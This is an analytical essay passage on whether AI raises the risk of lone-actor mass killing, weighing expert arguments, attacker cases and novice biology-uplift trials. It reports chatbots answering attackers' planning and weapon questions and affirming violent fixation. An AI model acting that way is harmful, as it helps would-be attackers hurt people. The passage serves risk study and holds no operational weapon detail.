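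Suppose that in nine years out of ten the safeguards hold and nobody can succeed, while in the tenth they fail and each person's chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, so 10,000 motivated people still produce an average of one success a year. But about ten successes now occur in the bad year and none in the others. The chance of at least one success in a given year drops from 63%, if attempts were independent, to about 10%. Assuming independence here would make disaster seem much more frequent than it is, and the bad year much milder.

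People also copy each other. Amodei notes that methods of murder seem to come and go like fads. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s while serial killing declined. He sees no technological change that explains this, and thinks violent people were imitating whoever was prominent at the time. Bostrom similarly argues that after one of his imaginary bombs destroyed the first city, everyone would know such an attack was possible, and people who had never considered one would get the idea.

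Imitation of this kind has an effect only after the first success, unless publicity about failed attempts also attracts people. The first AI-assisted mass killing could raise the attempt rate for years, or it could lead governments and companies to tighten security so much that nobody repeats it. The formula includes neither effect.

The table's ten-year column also assumes that someone who has done nothing for nine years is as likely to act in the tenth as in the first. Some angry people calm down, grow old or go to prison, and those most likely to act tend to do so early. Unless new people replace them at the same rate, the column overstates the risk. If AI brings in the extra 9,000 people, the third row is probably too high as well, because they would on average be less able than those who were already trying.

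### Hanson's doubt

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). People in technology were then saying that small groups and individuals could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical, and wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

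He later added two comments in support. The writer Kevin Kelly had asserted in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster and faster until the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an assault rifle, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

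This objection is serious because it is based on evidence, while the opposing case rests mostly on thought experiments. It also fits the historical record. The number of plots with unconventional weapons has mostly fallen since about 2000, and the most severe terrorist attacks were about as frequent in the 2000s as in the late 1970s. If the internet, cheap electronics and better biology did not empower extreme individuals as Joy expected, it is fair to ask why the next technology would.

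Kelly's version is probably too strong, because the damage one person can do seems to have grown in some areas, even if the number of people killed has not. Investigators said one of Kaczynski's bombs could have brought down an airliner, and 200 years ago there were no airliners to attack and no internet for a student like Morris to disrupt. The trend in deaths also depends on both attack and defence, which Bostrom allows for when he writes of vulnerabilities that one invention opens and another closes. A steady death toll might therefore mean that attackers became no more capable, or that airport security and public health improved as fast as attackers did.

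A flat trend in deaths is also weak evidence about Bostrom's own hypothesis, which concerns a technology that nobody has yet invented. Deaths would stay flat until somebody invented it. Hanson's evidence therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is also very hard to test, and it should persuade people less because no past data could count against it.

Hanson also worries about policy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to withstand such technologies would require far more surveillance and global government than exist now. Hanson replies that extreme but unlikely scenarios can be used to argue for less government as well as for more, and that nobody is good at weighing one kind against the other. Building the means to watch everyone would create a different danger, even if the original threat never came. Amodei shares part of this concern. He wants rules to start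 with company disclosure and become stricter only as evidence of danger builds up, although he thinks the time for targeted laws on biological weapons may be near.

### Who would want to

Torres objects to assessing the risk from weapons without considering who might use them. In one imagined world, nearly everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everyone is a pacifist. In another, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population has access to it, but everyone is a psychopath. Someone who counted only weapons would mistakenly choose to live in the second world. According to Torres, researchers have studied dangerous tools in detail but grouped all the possible users together as "terrorists" or "malicious actors".

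Most terrorists have goals that require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted a united Ireland, and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. Torres identifies other groups that might become dangerous only if they had the means. Some believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, or that nature would be better off without humans. Some negative utilitarians, philosophers who think the only moral aim is to reduce suffering, might conclude that an empty world would be best. Other people, such as school shooters, want to kill as many others as they can before they die.

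This list is based on what the various beliefs imply and doesn't show how many people would act on them. Torres gives no example of a negative utilitarian who has planned a mass killing. The argument is also most reassuring about human extinction, which very few political movements could want. An attack that kills a few thousand people, like al-Qaeda's in New York, is compatible with many more aims. Kempkey and colleagues point out that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population also risk losing recruits, money and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. That risk doesn't restrain a lone actor, who has no such supporters.

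Membership of the dangerous group also changes. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and criticises Bostrom for saying little about who belongs to it. He compares it to the richest 1%, whose members change every year. He thinks the useful question is what experiences bring a person into the group, and his own answer is totalitarian rule. The title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Because the example is fictional, it doesn't show how often totalitarian rule has this effect.

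There is better evidence that circumstances matter. Kempkey and colleagues cite recent editions of the Global Terrorism Index, which found that about nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, happen in countries in conflict. If motive were a fixed trait of a small share of people, terrorism would be spread far more evenly. However, organised groups carry out most of those attacks, so the figures may be less relevant to the isolated individuals in peaceful countries whom Amodei has in mind.

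Wars, ideologies, mental health care and perhaps AI systems themselves can therefore raise or lower N, the number of motivated people in the formula. Halving N reduces the average number of successes as much as halving each person's chance of success.

### What Amodei calls the best objection

Even someone with the motive and an AI system might, by luck, never attempt an attack. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict. The unskilled ones, who would gain most from AI, are perhaps the least likely to finish a long project. A biological attack could take months of careful work even with an AI system guiding every step. It might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and has no appeal for someone with military fantasies.

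Some evidence supports this objection. Angry people have quicker ways to do harm, and in Binder's data, some people who gave up on unconventional weapons turned to conventional ones. Even strongly committed people often don't act at home. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine of the Western jihadists who went abroad to fight came back to take part in a plot in the West. These fighters had already risked their lives for a cause, and some had combat training.

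Amodei replies that this kind of luck is "very flimsy protection", because what unstable people want can change unpredictably. He adds that ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology might one day allow attacks on chosen groups of people, which would add a new motive, and even an extremely rare motive only has to appear once. He would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people he sees a serious risk of a major one.

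His example is not a good fit, since the hijackers had an organisation that chose, trained and paid them. Kaczynski, who worked on bombs alone for 17 years, is a better one. It is true that one success would be enough, but that doesn't show how likely one is. If the objection is right, and each of 10,000 motivated people has only a one in ten million chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in a year is 0.1%. Amodei's reply works if the need for patience only somewhat reduces the number of attackers, but not if people with the motive almost never have the patience.

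AI agents may weaken the objection over time. An agent can do the tedious reading and calculation, so a plan that once took months might take its user a few evenings. Work with materials still requires a patient person, who has to wait, clean up and start again after a failure. The objection should therefore hold longest for physical attacks, and it is already weak for harm done entirely through a computer.

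### The Florida State University case

Some evidence has emerged since 2025 on what violent people do when they can consult an AI system. The most detailed public record is of the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, reported that the accused man's trial will not take place until June 2027, so the claims below about his actions are still allegations.

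The local television station WCTV obtained his conversations with ChatGPT from a state attorney's office and compared them with the police timeline. The magazine Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that he had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court and asked when the student union would be busiest. Minutes before the first shot, he asked a basic question about handling his weapon. ChatGPT answered it and offered to tailor the answer further.

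OpenAI said it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed belonged to the suspect, and gave the information to the police on its own initiative. When Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of the company a year later, OpenAI promised to cooperate. In court, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

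OpenAI gave that answer to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the men who died argues in another filing that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The courts will have to decide who is responsible, which is a separate question from how much difference the chatbot made.

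The conversations are ambiguous on that second question. Anyone who spends a week on a campus can see when a building is busy, and how courts treat school shooters is public knowledge. The last exchange is the most likely to have mattered. Since he asked at that moment, the man may not have known the answer, and without it he might have lost time or given up. But he might have been checking something he already knew, and a search engine could probably have told him too. Shootings at American universities happened before chatbots existed, and this one was no deadlier than many of those.

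### What threat assessors conclude

Other attackers have used chatbots in similar ways. A suicidal veteran who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained information already public on the internet and warnings against illegal acts. CNN reported, citing court documents, that a teenage boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of chatbot queries over nearly four months. A mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack.

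The case of the Finnish boy counts against the objection about patience, because he was young and presumably disturbed, yet he kept preparing for almost four months. But his long preparation with a chatbot did not lead him to a method more destructive than a knife attack, and according to Mother Jones, his victims survived.

Threat assessors are specialists, usually from mental health or law enforcement, who judge whether a particular person is likely to become violent and how to intervene. Mother Jones interviewed five leading threat assessors in the United States and Canada. They said that attacks involving chatbots are still few, but that dangerous cases in which someone used a chatbot are becoming more common, and that most of these are unknown to the public. One assessor had recently seen half a dozen such cases, mostly threats of violence at companies.

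Several of them thought chatbots unusually good at speeding up violent thinking and planning. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, calls the process "facilitated fixation". A vulnerable person looking for confirmation of how they feel gets it from a chatbot, which in the same conversation helps them make a plan they could not have made alone. Another assessor said that getting technical information makes insecure people feel powerful, and that chatbots can feed a delusion by repeating a person's own thoughts back to them.

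These accounts suggest that a chatbot can also strengthen motive, turning a person with violent thoughts into one with a plan. Joy, Bostrom and Amodei leave this out, since all three treat motive as given and ask what happens when ability spreads. If the accounts are right, AI would raise N as well as p in the formula. It might also lower N by calming people down or sending them to a crisis line, but no one would investigate those cases because there would be no attack.

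The assessors were cautious about blaming chatbots. One stressed that a single case doesn't prove that the technology alone can make someone violent, because attackers have complex motives with many influences. The gunman in Florida had suicidal thoughts, which were already common among mass shooters before chatbots. Mother Jones doesn't describe any comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. The assessors see only people whom someone has already reported as a danger, and most of the assessors spoke anonymously about confidential cases, so outsiders can't check how typical those cases are.

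### Has the attempt rate gone up?

An attacker's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that chatbots cause attacks. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones published its report. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that half of all young men use a chatbot every week and that 100 of them commit violent attacks in some year. Even if chatbots had no effect, investigators would find chatbot conversations on about 50 attackers' devices, and some of those conversations would mention the attack, just as earlier attackers left search histories. To show an effect, researchers would have to find more attacks than before, or worse ones, after allowing for other changes.

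Kempkey and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. They cite a review of terrorist plots showing that several attackers in 2025 used AI in planning, including the men behind the New Orleans truck attack and the Palm Springs clinic bombing. They saw little evidence that AI improved the results. Another review they cite, from September 2025, found no public case in which AI gave terrorists an ability they would have struggled to get otherwise. Terrorists in the European Union used generative AI for propaganda and hate speech in 2024, while the attacks were arson, bombings, stabbings and shootings.

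On this evidence, they rate near-term rises in the attempt rate and the success rate from AI-assisted planning as each a "realistic possibility", roughly a 40–50% chance. They consider a rise in severity unlikely for now. They give higher estimates for later, when agents can do more of the work themselves. The cases they reviewed involved models from 2025 and earlier, which could do much less than the models available to rent today, so the absence of an effect then is limited evidence of what attackers could do now.

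So far, people with violent motives have readily used AI, mostly for familiar kinds of attacks. Amodei predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, a substantial number of people with the motive but little ability would attempt mass killing, as already happens with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings. No public case yet shows someone using AI to move from a gun or a knife to a weapon that only specialists could make. That could be because the safeguards work, because the models were not good enough, or because such people do not want that kind of weapon.

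To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many people ask an AI system for help with a mass killing, what they ask for, and how many then give up. On social media, friends and strangers can see a threat and report it. But normally only the company that runs a chatbot can see users' conversations with it, and under many business contracts the company rarely looks.

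## Expert knowledge for novices: what the trials measured

Researchers can study whether AI systems could help an untrained person kill on a large scale by giving novices harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. They let some of the novices use an AI system and count how many in each group succeed. Most such trials concern biology. They measure how much of the information a model can provide a novice is able to put into practice.

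### Depth and breadth

A model may help a novice through depth, by matching a specialist on the specialist's own subject, or through breadth, by standing in for several specialists at once.

The evidence on depth is strong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gave models and people with doctorates the same open-ended questions for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each subject, biology and chemistry, had over 280 questions. The experts averaged 38% in biology. Models first beat them in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the experts, for a score of about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

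The Virology Capabilities Test asks virologists about laboratory problems in their own areas of expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the virologists answered 22.1% of the questions correctly and the leading model 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of the experts, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial.

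Breadth is harder to measure, because most tests cover one field at a time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs) know so many subfields that human experts struggle to match their range. For someone working alone, this may matter more than depth. As an invented example, suppose a project needs sound decisions in four fields, and a specialist has a 90% chance of getting their own field right but only a 20% chance in each of the others. The specialist's chance of getting all four right is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.7%. Someone with a model that is right 60% of the time in every field has a 13% chance, and a team of four specialists has a 66% chance. A model with mediocre knowledge of every field can therefore help a person working alone more than deep expertise in one field would, though still much less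 than a team of specialists would.

Aum Shinrikyo, which had few biologists, might have gained from breadth.

But test scores don't measure how well a user can get help from the system. Experts write the questions in technical language and supply the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad answer.

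### Written plans

The easiest way to include people in a test is to have them write a plan. Early trials of this type found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. They also describe an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which AI made no significant difference to how workable attack plans were.

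By 2025 the results had changed. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for an advanced laboratory procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible version, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rose less than 4.7-fold. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

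In a trial closer to actual misuse, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet group, and their plans contained far fewer errors that would have made the plans fail.

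With groups that small, one unusually able person can shift the average considerably. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise company trials for their small samples and for methods too different to compare. A plan's grade is also weak evidence of whether its author could carry it out, and Anthropic acknowledges that such trials leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

### The Active Site trial

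The largest test of novices in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

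*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 39 four-hour sessions and five tasks, three of them core, that together modelled an advanced procedure with both medical and harmful uses. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

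The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Every participant had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, four did (5.2%).

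Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded, which suggests that AI helped people start the work and get further through it, although it didn't measurably help them finish it.

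AI users sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. Pictures might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### Why nine completions settle so little

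Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues could say only that the success rate with AI was between 0.24 and 2.62 times the rate without it, a range that includes both a large hindrance and a large help.

The researchers had planned for far higher success rates: 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. If AI truly doubled the odds of finishing, raising a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would miss even a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

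To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gave them 765 results from 153 people, including many successes on the easier tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. This result deserves less weight than one planned in advance, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because it assumes that AI's effect on one task is evidence about its effect on the others.

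These results do not rule out that AI made a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies with non-significant results run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits researchers set beforehand as acceptable. By their yardstick of a fivefold gain, the trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models, because both ranges end well below five, but a doubling remains quite possible. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that there was probably no large effect, but some signs of modest help.

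The trial was also easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a lone actor would have to find without attracting attention. Participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. But participants had eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, while someone planning an attack could take longer, study at home and practise with AI for months.

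Results from such trials go out of date quickly. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The METR post therefore proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker benchmark tests correctly.

### What forecasters made of it

Most forecasters expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how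 hard it is to begin, though 17 virologists are too few to be sure.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

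Before that, the forecasters had considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A smaller rise makes sense because a laboratory trial gives evidence only about technical success, which is one part of the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six parameters, which run from how many people have the resources and intent, through technical and operational success, to whether an epidemic follows and how many die. Better help for novices would also not affect the risk from accidents or from trained people.

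### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Many readers of the trial thought that so few people finished because they lacked practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after going through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

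They concentrated on a core task that began at the computer. Participants had to choose the right parts from a list and a suitable way to assemble them before doing the work by hand. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which looked like a 21% success rate at the practical stage, and poor manual skill seemed to explain most of the failures.

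However, many of the 56 had requested several parts, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed were following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

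That is probably too generous. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, and some of the others would have spoiled the practical work too. But the transcripts support the main point, because the models frequently gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, reporting that AI users asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

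Better models can't make a novice's hands steadier, but they can stop recommending the wrong parts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. The 2025 models also handled badly written questions much worse, and novices often write such questions. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

This prediction is based on the quality of the advice, and past predictions of this kind give reason for caution. The forecasters who expected 27% of the AI group to finish also knew that models gave excellent answers on tests. After learning the results, they expected only 7% to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis, and the figures look low if bad advice was a main cause of failure.

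### Novices at a computer

If practical work is the obstacle, AI should help more with tasks that don't require it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology problems, all done on a computer. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, worked through many questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

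Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had taken four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three of the four. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, says the gaps were largest on the longer and more complex tasks.

The multiple sounds more impressive than the scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. An accuracy of 17% is low for someone who needs every step of a plan to be right. The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few participants also found some of the questions online, and some had experience testing AI models, which most novices would lack.

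The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a measure for this, which they call the synergy ratio:

S = performance of person with AI / the better of person alone and AI alone

If a person scores 5% alone, a model scores 25% alone and together they score 17%, the person's uplift is 3.4, but S is 0.68. The person has worsened the model's work, perhaps by asking the wrong thing or overruling correct answers. For a computer task, a malicious novice could avoid this by handing the whole job to an AI agent. Someone in a laboratory can't do that unless they have machines that can do the practical work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI systems ran laboratory robots successfully, but those robots belonged to research teams.

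Both studies used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones, but the laboratory may not explain the whole difference between 4.16 and 1.42. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies, and the reanalysis supports that warning, because many people in the Active Site trial went wrong at a stage done on a computer. AI's help depended on whether the models were good at the particular problem, as well as on whether the problem involved physical work.

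### Did AI double or triple the chance of success?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This was one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. The Active Site trial tested models from the same period, including Claude Opus 4. Its best estimate was a gain of about 1.4-fold, with a margin of error that includes a doubling but not a tripling.

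The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's published trial scored written plans for acquiring a weapon, while Active Site counted people who completed practical tasks with materials already on site. Amodei also had in mind a person with a technical degree, but the trial included humanities students.

In principle, both could be right. Suppose that without AI a person has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and, given a sound plan, a 10% chance of carrying it out, so a 2% chance of doing both. If AI doubles the first chance to 40% and multiplies the second by 1.4, to 14%, the chance of doing both rises to 5.6%, nearly three times as high. This probably overstates the combined effect. People in the trial had to do some of their own planning, so the 1.4 already includes some of AI's effect on planning.

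The mid-2025 evidence can't tell us how likely a plan is to work from its score. A plan that earns 2.5 times as many marks doesn't have 2.5 times the chance of working, because if both plans contain one fatal error, neither has any chance. "Perhaps doubling" is a reasonable guess about those models, but a claim of tripling would need better evidence than Anthropic has published. Doubling the trial's 6.6% gives about 13%, but a real attacker without a ready-made laboratory would start well below 6.6%.

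Amodei went further, writing that without safeguards the models of early 2026 were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a technical degree through the whole process. Results from later tests are mixed. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that no participant in a trial of catastrophic scenarios wrote a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and much improved by the model. The model tended to propose complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell which plans were feasible. That weakness would hurt novices most, since an expert could spot an impractical plan.

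Anthropic nevertheless still treats biology as a high-risk area. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version for general use has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biological tasks.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced cook knows from the sound of the pan when to turn the fish. Sceptics of AI-assisted biological attacks argue that laboratory work depends on thousands of such judgements, so people with good instructions still fail. Long before chatbots, Rosenau drew a similar lesson from Aum Shinrikyo's failures.

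Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is bodily, like the cook's movements. Some belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. They then rank skills by how long they think each takes to learn: days for basic manual techniques with a supervisor and weeks without one, weeks to months for following a procedure in order, and years for diagnosing a failure that no manual describes.

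They argue that the simplest route to serious harm requires only the easier skills in that range. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter a biological engineering competition each year.

However, most of those students had teachers, whom a lone actor would lack. The figures also don't show whether a harmful project could succeed on basic skills alone, and the argument depends most on the claim that it could.

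In the Active Site trial, single skills were easier to learn than the sceptics thought. Its designers expected one core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, the eight participants also did surprisingly well on basic laboratory work whether or not they had Claude, so Anthropic found no uplift but began to doubt that tacit knowledge was as large an obstacle as people said. However, completing all three of Active Site's core tasks within eight weeks was harder than almost anyone had forecast, and only 6.6% of the internet group did it.

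It is unclear whether AI can supply the tacit knowledge that novices lack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from examples of models' answers that the models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise argues that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. The high scores on troubleshooting questions support this for judgement that can be written down, but they don't show that a novice can use the advice. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better on the only task with enough successes to test this.

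The UK AI Security Institute reports the opposite from its own studies, in which novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It gives no figures. Persistent people may ask more questions and also succeed more often, so the link doesn't prove that the questions helped.

The disagreement is about whether a dangerous project would at some point need judgement that takes years to learn and, if so, whether a novice could get it from a model by describing what they see. The 2025 trial suggests that novices mostly couldn't, at least with the models of that time. Much of the case that this is changing comes from SecureBio's researchers, who designed the Virology Capabilities Test and contributed to the computer-based study, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge. These four pieces of evidence are therefore less independent than they look.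 A new laboratory trial by a different team would be more informative than further argument from either side.

### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

The trials tested novices working alone at a bench, which is close to a lone actor's situation. Chan and colleagues think AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, and that their lack of expertise and the practical work still hold them back. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while a specialist in the field itself would mostly work faster.

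Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into practical capability more easily than individuals do, because a group can give the practical work to whoever is best at it, buy equipment and have members check each other. This isn't automatic, since a group can also share its leader's delusions, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

Insiders already have access to a laboratory and often the skills to use it. They can bypass checks that would stop an outsider, which makes the safeguards on an AI model less important. If prosecutors were right about Ivins, he needed no help with the science. AI might matter more for a junior employee who has access but lacks expertise, a combination that no trial has reproduced.

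States have specialists and advanced equipment, so AI improves their chances of success least in relative terms. But a small relative gain for a state could still be larger in absolute terms than a big relative gain for a lone novice. The novice's gain is more serious only if very many novices are willing to act, as in the argument about ability and motive.

These judgements about groups, insiders and states rest on reasoning, because almost all the laboratory evidence is about novices working alone. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts but explains that these trials are harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

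## One person with the output of a team: the recorded cases

The laboratory trials measured whether AI gives novices knowledge, but a lone actor is also short of labour. Kaczynski, who made every bomb by hand, averaged about one a year. Extra workers would have sped him up much more than extra advice.

AI agents can supply that labour only for work done on a computer. The evidence therefore comes from computer crime, where AI companies and security researchers have documented cases since 2025.

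### Why hours used to limit a hacker

Morris's worm needed no further work from him because it did the same thing to every machine. Stealing from an organisation or blackmailing it takes different work each time. Somebody has to find out how a hospital's or council's systems are arranged, read through the files, decide what is valuable and deal with the victim.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a shortage of programs that exploit software flaws, and of skilled people to use them, used to limit such operations. States were short of skilled people too. North Korea places workers under false identities in remote jobs at large American technology companies to earn money for the regime. These workers used to need years of training, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes as a major bottleneck. With AI, people who cannot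 write basic code now pass the interviews and keep the jobs.

For someone working alone, the limit is simple arithmetic:

victims per month = hours the attacker works per month / hours of the attacker's own time per victim

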